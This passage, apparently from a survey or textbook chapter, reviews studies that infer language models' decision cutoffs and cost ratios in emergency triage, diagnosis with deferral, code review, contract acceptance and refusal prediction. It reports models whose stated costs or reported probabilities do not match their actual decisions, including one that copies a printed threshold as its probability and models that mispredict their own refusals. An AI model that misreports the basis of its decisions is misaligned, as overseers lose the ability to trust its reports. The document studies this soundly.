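Yamin and colleagues think that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. The tool reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, whose probabilities ranked emergencies well above most other cases. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

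A lower cutoff can't easily explain that last detail, because it usually produces more false alarms as well as more hits. With a referral counted as the positive answer, ChatGPT Health's hit rate of 48% and false alarm rate of 10% give a d' of 1.2 and a criterion c of +0.7 under the signal detection formulas. The criterion is strict, but the sensitivity is also low. If the two distributions have equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d' of 2.3. A judge with that sensitivity who missed half of the emergencies only because of a high cutoff would refer about 1% of the other patients, whereas ChatGPT Health referred 10%.

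Yamin and colleagues report the same gap in another form. GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed ChatGPT Health to catch more emergencies than it did, at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers suggest that the tool may not follow a consistent set of priorities, in which case no single cutoff would describe its decisions.

They also couldn't reproduce the tool, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. This matters because all the recovered defaults, including GPT-5-mini's, leaned towards avoiding missed emergencies. If ChatGPT Health leaned the other way, something in the product or the test's four-answer format may have raised the cutoff. Alternatively, the model may have given the missed patients probabilities below even a cautious cutoff.

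The diagnosis also depends heavily on asthma, which accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. Without the two asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health caught 27 of 32 emergencies. That gives a d' of 2.3 and a c of about +0.1, so both the low sensitivity and the strict criterion largely disappear. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the tool caught all 128 variants. Adding those to the original 64 emergencies raises the share it caught from 48% to 83%.

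The asthma label itself is open to doubt. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked a physician to review a sample of models' answers without seeing how they had been scored. The physician did not agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler. If the physician is right, ChatGPT Health's usual answer to that case was reasonable.

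Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested how much the rate depends on the form of the answer. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the reference variant of each of the four emergency vignettes in four formats. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the original four levels.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
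| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Every under-triaged answer in the third row was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", though many were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. These answers were scored as missed emergencies because the rules counted only the main recommendation. When the same models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

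The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that each format draws a new response from the model, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

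None of these experiments reproduces the original test, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health and used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On those variants, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four. Still, a rate that can move from 21% to 50% with the answer format is weak evidence of a fixed cutoff. The yes-or-no question that Yamin and colleagues used could also distort the estimate, because "no" always meant staying away from the emergency department, and a preference for that word would have looked like a higher cutoff.

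### Telling a model what the errors cost

A recovered cost ratio would be more convincing if it changed when the experimenter changed the costs. Yamin and colleagues tested this by stating in the decision prompt how costly a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, using one of seven ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. They then recovered the ratio from the new decisions, using the probabilities the model had given when costs weren't mentioned.

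GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also followed them over most of the range when they could reason first. Without reasoning, their recovered ratios stayed high and hardly changed, so they kept referring patients at low probabilities even when told that unnecessary visits were the worse error.

The two Claude models moved in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but by less than the prompt's ratio required. The shortfall was largest at extreme ratios such as 0.1 and 100. One possible reason is that the models combined the stated ratio with their own default ratio, much as Tulu 3 combined stated probabilities with its own in Moon's quiz. A model with a default ratio of 10 that weighted both equally on a logarithmic scale would act on a ratio of 32 when given 100 and 1 when given 0.1.

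The way the ratio is measured could also explain part of the shortfall. A ratio of 100 puts the cutoff just below 1%, and an experimenter can locate that cutoff well only if the model's probability estimates fall on both sides of it. If the lowest estimates are 2% or 3%, the recovered ratio depends on the assumed shape of the curve, as the flip points beyond the tested range did in the rice example.

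Stating the cutoff directly, for example by telling the model to refer at a probability of 9% or more, produced similar results. The models that could reason before answering did much better than the small models in Moon's quiz.

The prompt that Yamin and colleagues print gave the models a good deal of help. It assigns a numerical cost to each error, tells the model that it has training in decision analysis and asks it to minimise expected cost. The paper nevertheless describes these instructions as ordinary language, similar to guidance from a clinical service. A model that follows them may respond less precisely to a hospital policy that says to "err on the side of caution". The test shows that the recovered ratio measures something that stated costs can change, but not that a model weighs costs in the same way when nobody mentions them.

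### A cutoff on the model's own scale

The imaginary model with a cost ratio of 4 refers patients once it estimates the probability of an emergency at 20%. If its probabilities are well calibrated, one in five patients at that level has an emergency, so the model sends four of them to hospital unnecessarily for each emergency it catches. If its probabilities are off, the same cutoff leads to a different number of unnecessary visits per emergency.

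| Patients given 20% who really have an emergency | Unnecessary visits per emergency among them | Cost ratio recovered from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | 4 |
| 7.7% | 12 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |

The recovered ratio is the same in every row because it depends only on the model's decisions and reported probabilities. The middle column gives the ratio that a well-calibrated judge would need to treat these borderline patients the same way. In the second row, the model's reported odds are 1 to 4, but the real odds are 1 to 12. Because the reported odds are three times too high, the model makes the same referrals as a well-calibrated judge whose cost ratio is three times the recovered one.

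Most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, which makes their default ratios hard to compare. If two models send the same patients to hospital but one reports higher probabilities throughout, that model will have a higher cutoff and a lower cost ratio. It will seem to give less weight to missed emergencies, even though both models make the same decisions. The models' high AUROCs don't prevent this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged but lower a cutoff of 20% to 10%, raising the recovered ratio from 4 to 9.

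Random errors in the reported probabilities matter much less than a consistent tendency to overstate risk, because they tend to cancel out over many cases. In their study of medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five separate estimates for each case changed the ratios by less than 2%.

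Studies of doctors face the same difficulty. Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, asked 202 clinicians to estimate the probability that patients had influenza and decide how to manage them. Using logistic curves, the researchers found that the cutoff for starting treatment was 63% on the clinicians' own estimates. But 56% of those estimates were higher than the probability from a published risk score, and only 23% were within a quarter of it. When the researchers then gave the clinicians a calculated probability that took account of a home test, the cutoff was 59%. The clinicians seem to have applied much the same cutoff to their own inflated estimates as to the calculated probabilities, so better estimates could change which patients they treat even if their priorities stay the same.

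Another approach is to measure every judge's cutoff on one external scale, which makes the cutoffs easier to compare. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, showed eye specialists 50 invented patients with raised eye pressure and asked only whether they would recommend treatment. A risk calculator supplied each patient's chance of developing glaucoma within five years. The average cutoff among 56 specialists was 23%, although the most common values fell between 10 and 20%. A specialist with a high cutoff might still either tolerate more risk or underestimate it, the same ambiguity as in the frozen lake example.

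Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose the cutoff using local cases that doctors have already reviewed. The hospital decides how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit, then finds the cutoff on the model's scale that minimizes the weighted total of both errors on those cases. If the hospital sets this ratio at 5, a well-calibrated model should refer at a probability of one in six, or 17%. A model that overstates the odds threefold should refer at 37.5%, which corresponds to a stated ratio of only 1.7. Telling that model to use a ratio of 5 would send too many patients to hospital, even if it followed the instruction perfectly.

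This method leaves the probabilities uncorrected. It works only while the model's rankings remain good and its errors stay much the same, and new kinds of patients could change both. Some models' reported confidence may also help doctors decide which cases to review. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of interactive triage, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly under-triaged a patient than when they were right.

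The frequency of real emergencies also depends on the definition. They make up 11% of the main set and 51% of the expanded one, largely because the expanded set counts doubtful cases as emergencies. Relabelling a doubtful case changes how well calibrated a model looks, but not the probability it gave or the decision it made.

The word "need" creates a further problem. Unlike whether ice breaks, whether a patient needs emergency care depends partly on how much risk a doctor is willing to accept. A model might give an asthma patient a 90% probability of needing emergency care because it treats even a 3% chance of respiratory failure as enough to justify a trip to hospital. Some of the model's caution would then be included in the probability and missing from the recovered cost ratio. Asking for the chance of a defined outcome, such as respiratory failure within 24 hours, would keep more of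 that value judgement out of the estimate. Checking the calibration of those answers would require records of real patients, because an invented patient has no outcome.

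## Medical diagnosis with the option to defer: stated and revealed cutoffs

Yamin and colleagues needed two queries for each of 1,248 patient descriptions to find the cutoffs in emergency triage. Asking a model for its cutoff, or for the costs behind it, would be much quicker. They tried this in their study of medical diagnosis, but the models' stated costs were mostly a poor guide to their decisions.

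DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning judged whether a patient had structural heart disease, whether a patient had diabetes or prediabetes, and whether a child had a fever or colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real health data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by a pediatrician. Each model gave its probability that the patient was ill in one query. In a separate query, it chose to diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose the patient as not ill, or defer.

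### Three answers, two boundaries

If p is the model's probability that the patient is ill, the answer "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm and "not ill" one of p × C_miss, as in the break-even formula. Deferring adds a third cost, C_defer, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. "Not ill" is therefore cheaper than deferring when p is below C_defer / C_miss, and "ill" is cheaper than deferring when p is above 1 − C_defer / C_false alarm. Between those two boundaries, the model should defer. Suppose a miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1:

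| Cost of deferring | "Not ill" | Defer | "Ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | below 20% | never | above 20% |
| 0.4 | below 10% | 10–60% | above 60% |
| 0.2 | below 5% | 5–80% | above 80% |
| 0.04 | below 1% | 1–96% | above 96% |

When deferring costs 0.8 or more, it never has the lowest expected cost, and the boundaries merge into the usual break-even point of 20%. As the cost of deferring falls below 0.8, the boundaries move apart, even though the costs of the two errors stay the same. In the row where deferring costs 0.2, an experimenter would put the flip point at 5% if they counted deferrals as caution, but at 80% if they counted only "ill".

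The cost ratio C_miss / C_false alarm equals (1 − upper boundary) / lower boundary, so an experimenter who knows both boundaries can still calculate it. But if a model defers for almost everyone, the numerator and denominator are both tiny, which makes the ratio unreliable. In the bottom row, moving the lower boundary from 1% to 2% halves the ratio from 4 to 2.

### Stated costs and actual decisions

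Yamin and colleagues asked each model to assign numerical costs to a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, once for the task in general and once for a particular patient. They combined these costs with the model's own probabilities to find the decision with the lowest expected cost for each patient, then counted how often the model had made that decision. They repeated this with costs inferred from the model's decisions.

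| Model | Matches using stated costs | Matches using stated costs for that patient | Matches using inferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three answers at random, which would match a third of them. The models tended to state a higher ratio of C_miss to C_false alarm than their decisions implied, and GPT-5 also overstated the relative cost of deferring. On the diabetes task, its stated costs at minimal reasoning matched none of its decisions, while the inferred costs matched 98.6%. Without that task, the stated costs would match about 32% of decisions and the inferred costs about 77%, still a large gap.

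The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted and scored them on the same decisions. As in the triage study, a high match rate also means little when a model gives nearly every patient the same answer. In three of the 16 combinations of model and task, the general stated costs matched more decisions than the inferred costs did. This can happen because the researchers fitted the inferred costs to make the decisions as probable as possible, and those costs don't necessarily give the most exact matches.

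The wording of the questions may also explain part of the gap. The researchers asked what the costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system, which a model could answer sensibly without describing its own behaviour. That question also described a deferral as a referral for further testing, whereas in the decision query a deferral only meant answering "No" when asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient. A model could reasonably assign a high cost to further testing and still answer "No".

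### A probability makes models more decisive

In some tasks, the models deferred for nearly every patient, so their inferred cost of deferring was close to zero. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the decision prompt, the models deferred less and their inferred costs of deferring rose. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate from the separate query, which would have added no information for a model already acting on it. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the share of decisions that fitted a single set of costs rose from 74.6% to 100%.

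This may be because the prompt described the probability as having "been estimated" without specifying by whom. A model could have treated its own estimate as a second opinion, or as a sign that the case was clear enough to decide. Either way, a cutoff inferred from descriptions without a probability may not apply when one is included.

The researchers tested this by predicting how much each model would improve if it kept its inferred costs but used the true probabilities. These predictions had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also let the costs change to those implied by the new decisions. The method did better when the prompt stated the costs instead. The correlation was 0.56 when the researchers assumed that the models adopted those costs exactly, and 0.91 when they used the costs the models seemed to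 have adopted.

### Deferring to a person or an expert

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured eight models' readiness to defer on hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, which bears on whether that readiness is a stable trait of each model. Each model read how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. The researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%.

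| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

By the break-even formula, GPT-5-mini acts as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. A threshold over 100% can't be interpreted this way, because the fitted escalation rate stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but the reverse is true for GPT-5, so size doesn't predict the threshold. The threshold was also largely unrelated to a model's apparent estimate of its own accuracy. The straight-line fit is a rough summary, since several models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

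Deferral may not depend on its cost at all. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert for a fee. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing. At the highest fee, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, so asking was always worse than guessing. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Fitting a deferral cost to the choices of the model that asked most often would give a negative value, as if deferring were a benefit.

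A small fee of 0.1 points made four of the seven models request help more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. The models could read the fee correctly but had trouble using it. In a purely numerical task that gave them the relevant accuracies and costs, they chose the higher-scoring option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Still, they requested help more often when they were less confident.

In a further experiment on three of these models, a rule with a single threshold fitted the decisions almost perfectly. But You and colleagues usually couldn't find that threshold within the range of conditions they tested, so the rule probably fitted well because the models gave nearly the same answer throughout.

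### Does the model act on the probability it reports?

All the costs inferred in the diagnosis study depend on the assumption that a model acts on the probability it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the same four tasks and models, using two checks that don't require knowing the model's costs.

One check is whether the reported probability reflects all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 patients as ill and is right about 20 of them. Among the other 60, only 10 are ill. The illness rate is therefore 50% in the first group and 17% in the second, so the model must have used information that the reported 30% left out.

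All 16 combinations of model and task failed this check, but by different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6% for the other three models. Random variation in the reports could account for some of the failure, because a noisy report can fail the check even if the estimate behind it drives the decision. When the researchers repeated the same query, the reported probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

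The other check is whether decisions shift towards "ill" as the reported probability rises. With three answers, the share of deferrals may rise and then fall, so the researchers looked for any ranking of the answers under which the decisions shifted steadily towards "ill". The shift was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, the data were compatible with a shift but did not clearly show one. In the remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, decisions moved the wrong way.

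Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both checks cannot be distinguished by its answers alone from a roughly rational agent that believes the probabilities it reports. They compare passing to failing to disprove that the model believes what it reports. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

### When stating the costs changes the probability

A probability should depend on the evidence, not on how serious an error would be. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, found that the probabilities models give in code review can change with the seriousness of an error. They asked four models how likely a software patch was to fail its tests, and whether to accept it, using two prompts with the same patch and evidence. One prompt treated accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one as equally serious, and gave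 a rejection threshold of 50%. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, and gave a threshold of about 9.1%.

The reported probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, counting changes in either direction. Most of that was ordinary variation between runs, since repeating an unchanged prompt produced changes only 2.0 to 6.8 points smaller, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the difference could have been zero. On average, three models lowered their probabilities and Grok-4.3 raised them slightly.

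Mistral-medium-3.5's answers show how this could mislead an experimenter. When a second model had marked a patch as clear, Mistral reported a probability exactly equal to the threshold printed in the prompt in 37 of 80 cases, and rejected the patch each time. It never reported that number in the 80 matching cases where the prompt left out the threshold. A fit to those answers could suggest that the model was applying a 9.1% cutoff to its own estimate, when it may have copied the number or chosen a probability to justify its decision.

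High agreement between a model's reported probabilities and its decisions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.5's decisions matched its reported probabilities under the 10:1 rule in 97% of cases, but they led to 3.7 times the losses of rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same rule to the probabilities the model had reported under equal costs, losses fell to 1.08 times those of rejecting every patch, mainly because the rule then rejected nearly all of them. The costs and the threshold always changed together, so the experiment can't show which one changed the probabilities.

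Kudum and colleagues recommend asking for the probability without mentioning costs, as the diagnosis study did. Its researchers also tried including the costs in the probability query. This changed the estimates more than repeating the plain query did, especially for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. For three of the four models, the probabilities from the query with costs did worse on the check for missing information. Llama was the exception, but its inferred cost ratios were the most sensitive to which set of probabilities the researchers used.

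The tests with added noise and averaged estimates, described in the triage section, address only random errors, so they can't rule out a consistent shift of this kind. Separate queries keep the costs from affecting the reported number, but the costs in the decision query might still change the model's estimate there. The fit would then treat a change in the model's estimate as a change in its priorities.

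### One cutoff for accepting contracts

A task in which failure costs money also provides evidence for a single cutoff. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined.

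For each level of earnings so far, the researchers found the stated chance of success that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. They also implied that the models were risk-averse. For example, if a model with no earnings so far accepts only contracts with more than a 70% chance of success, it treats losing a dollar as 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good.

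This is good evidence that the models' answers were consistent, but it probably overstates how closely they kept to a cutoff. Each model gave its probability and its decision in the same reply, so it could easily make them agree. The average also gives equal weight to every level of earnings, including extreme ones with very little data. To have earned $8 before the last contract, a model would normally need a series that began with eight solvable tasks. Only two of the 512 series did, and a cutoff chosen afterwards will usually fit two decisions perfectly.

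The risk aversion may come partly from the instructions, which told the models to decline contracts unless they were confident of success. A consistent cutoff did not guarantee good decisions, because all the models overestimated their chances of success. They accepted contracts that their own cutoffs would have ruled out if their estimates had been accurate.

### Predicting refusals near the boundary

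An experimenter could ask a model to predict its answer instead of asking for its costs. Gondil (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings. A model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation. Overall, the four models were very good at predicting which requests they would refuse, with a d' between 2.4 and 3.5. Their predictions were less accurate for requests they refused in some wordings and answered in others.

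| Share of wordings refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Each percentage in the table is the share of correct predictions. GPT-5.2's d' fell from 1.78 for requests it consistently answered to 0.51 for those it usually answered. Some decline is unavoidable because varying behaviour is harder to predict. If a model refuses one wording out of three, always predicting an answer is right 67% of the time, which is about GPT-5.2's accuracy. Both Claude models did better, so their predictions must have accounted for some of the effects of the wording.

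Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that the models switch fairly sharply between answering and refusing. The design can't support that conclusion, because with three wordings the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A request at the flip point would have ended up in one of the neighbouring groups.

The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their mistakes. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its wrong predictions at the highest of five confidence levels. Two of the models also tended to overpredict refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that didn't happen and missed only three that did, and Llama 3.1 405B predicted that it would refuse almost a third of the requests it consistently answered. An experimenter who relied on these predictions would conclude that both models were more cautious than they are.

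## One decision put three ways: does the cutoff stay put?

Models are poor at describing their own cutoffs, but an experimenter can also compare their decisions across prompts. If two prompts call for the same action at every level of risk, a model that follows its instructions and has one estimate of the risk should change its answer at the same estimate under both. If a model doesn't, the wording has affected either its estimate or how it acts on that estimate.

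The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder ran this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026. In one task, a model read a patient's age, medical history and habits and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, these three descriptions of the decision all give the same cutoff:

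| Description | What the prompt states | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Costs | Missing the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient | 2p > 1 − p |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not | 2p − (1 − p) > 0 |

A model that puts the risk at 40% should screen the patient whether the question gives a threshold or costs, and it should also accept the equivalent bet. If it screens but turns down the bet, its cutoff for the bet must be above 40%.

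The same equivalence holds for any ratio r. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability p of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is also the break-even probability when a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give cutoffs of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

The threshold prompt states the cutoff, while the other two require the model to calculate it. A model with a steady estimate could still get that calculation wrong. It might also weight missed kidney disease more heavily than the stated ratio implies. The three descriptions imply the same cutoff only for a model that uses the stated payoffs and decides solely by their average.

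### One hidden belief behind 16 answers

To locate a cutoff, we need the model's estimate for each case. The triage study used a single reported probability, which varies from one query to the next. Smolin and Wilder instead inferred the estimate from 16 answers to separate queries about the same case. One answer was a numerical probability, and two were multiple-choice judgements of how likely the event was. Twelve were decisions with a stated threshold, cost ratio or bet, and the last was a decision with no rule.

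Nine models gave these answers on 500 cases in each of three domains. The first domain was kidney disease. In the second, the models judged whether a player was a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. In the third, they judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response.

The researchers assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For each decision prompt, the chance that the model acts depends on z:

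logit P(act) = k + s × logit(z)

Here logit means log-odds, so logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). Each prompt has its own k, which sets how readily the model acts, and its own slope s, which must be positive. The model acts half the time when the right-hand side is zero, so the cutoff is

z* = 1 / (1 + exp(k / s)).

Suppose the fit gives a slope of 2 for both the threshold prompt and the bet, with k equal to 1.39 for the threshold and 0 for the bet. The cutoffs are then 33% for the threshold and 50% for the bet. This model follows the threshold correctly but takes a bet that pays two to one only when the odds are at least even.

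Nobody can observe z directly, so the fit estimates it from the answers, assuming that the numerical reports scatter around z. The cutoff is therefore a level on the model's own probability scale, as in the triage study.

### What would count against a single belief

With enough freedom, one hidden number, z, could fit almost any set of answers, so Smolin and Wilder tested whether it could predict answers they had held back. They inferred z from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. If the answers didn't reflect a consistent estimate, these predictions would be little better than chance.

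They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values. As with the AUROC, guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. The researchers kept only cases where they could read all 16 answers. This removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so its result there may not represent its usual behaviour.

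Two further checks tested whether the description was too simple. The first added a second hidden number, which would have improved the predictions if the models had been responding to two separate quantities, such as the risk and how sympathetic the patient seemed. The second replaced the straight line in the equation with a more flexible rising curve, which would have improved the predictions if the line had the wrong shape. Neither change noticeably improved them.

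The researchers also checked whether the decisions contained information about the truth that z did not, much as Yamin and colleagues did with reported probabilities in medical diagnosis. For highly capable models, the association between decisions and truth that remained after accounting for z was below 5% of the event's base rate. This supports treating z as a reasonable summary of the information those models used.

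None of these checks requires the cutoff to stay the same. Because every prompt has its own k and s, a model that screened at 20% and bet only at 60% could fit the equation perfectly. This helps explain why *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal et al., 2025) found that models often bet against their stated beliefs, even when the models were accurate or well calibrated. A model that reports a 60% chance but turns down a two-to-one bet may be reporting its actual estimate and applying a cutoff above 60% to bets.

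The results also affect how many queries an experimenter needs. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This supports the shortcut in the triage study, at least for strong models. For weak models, a single reported probability was much less predictive.

### Where the cutoffs fell

Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted cutoffs for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, had cutoffs that were close to the instructed values and nearly the same under all three descriptions. Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B followed them least closely. The weaker models' cutoffs shifted systematically with the description. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold or cost ratio.

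A second test used one curve for every description, without a separate k and s for each prompt. The chance of acting depended only on how far z was above or below the instructed cutoff. The researchers fitted this curve to two of the descriptions and used it to predict decisions under the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. The explained variation is better evidence of a stable cutoff, because the predictions could still rank a model's bets correctly if the model raised all its betting cutoffs by a similar amount.

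GPT-5.6 Terra's good result covers only instructed cutoffs up to 33.3%, so the test can't show whether the model would wait for 90% certainty if told to. Option A was also always the action (screening, accepting the bet or voting a player out), so a preference for the first option would lower the cutoffs under all three descriptions. Comparing the descriptions would not reveal this preference, though a strong one would have pulled Terra's cutoffs away from the instructed values.

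Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher cutoffs for bets. A risk-averse agent gives more weight to losses and less to large gains, so it needs a higher chance of winning before it bets. Barkan and colleagues found risk aversion in models that accepted or declined paid programming contracts.

The cost description can help check this explanation. Take an agent that values x points at 1 − exp(−0.2x), a standard formula for risk aversion. Its cutoff is 40% for the two-to-one bet, and 18% instead of 5% for the 19-to-1 bet. But if it treats the costs as lost points, a loss of 2 is more than twice as bad as a loss of 1, so its cutoff for screening falls from 33% to 31%. This kind of risk aversion should therefore raise the cutoffs for bets and slightly lower those for costs. If both rose, arithmetic errors or a tendency not to act would be a more likely explanation. If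 only the cutoffs for bets rose, the model might be risk-averse, or it might just avoid recommending gambling, though the latter would be less plausible for a decision about a patient's kidneys.

Other experiments confirm that equivalent wordings can greatly change small models' behavior. In the quiz, Moon also stated the same 75% rule for abstaining in several ways. Abstention averaged 20% under the original wording, 24% when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% in the original wording moved abstention only 5.5 percentage points in the wrong direction.

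On average, the models declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions, which fails Moon's check for fixed beliefs. The figure was 40% for one version. Moon cautions that the stated threshold may have changed the model's belief, or that some of the reversals may be noise.

Larger or newer models may still show framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as gains or as losses. They could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards. Across the 18 combinations of model and card limit, the wording affected the model's choices in 10 and changed the share of safe choices by less than the researchers' 10-point limit in 2. The other 6 were inconclusive. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Ge and others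 in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording, so the effect seems to depend on the type of model.

### The same case, reasoned through again

The equation uses one belief for each case, but the 16 answers came from separate queries, and the model reasoned from scratch in each. If its estimate changes with the reasoning, z is an average. Smolin and Wilder measured this variation in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked each model to reason about how likely the event was, without asking for a number, five times for each of 30 cases per domain. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

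About half the variation in the model's probabilities for the same case came from which piece of reasoning it started with. If the answers to one case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average answers for different pieces of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would the answers following any single piece. Reasoning may account for more than half of the variation. The prompt for the probability also told the model to reason first, so some of the variation among answers with the same starting text came from reasoning too.

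The starting text also affected decisions. In a larger run, the researchers used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 answers after each one. Probability reports and decisions usually predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than different pieces about the same case. Predictions across different pieces still beat chance, so the instances of a model had a good deal in common.

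In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds described in text. When they transplanted the opening of a model's reasoning from one decision into another and forced it to act, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. Changes in the model's reported beliefs along the way did not consistently explain changes in the action it preferred. Reasoning can therefore influence a decision in ways that don't depend on the estimate the model reports.

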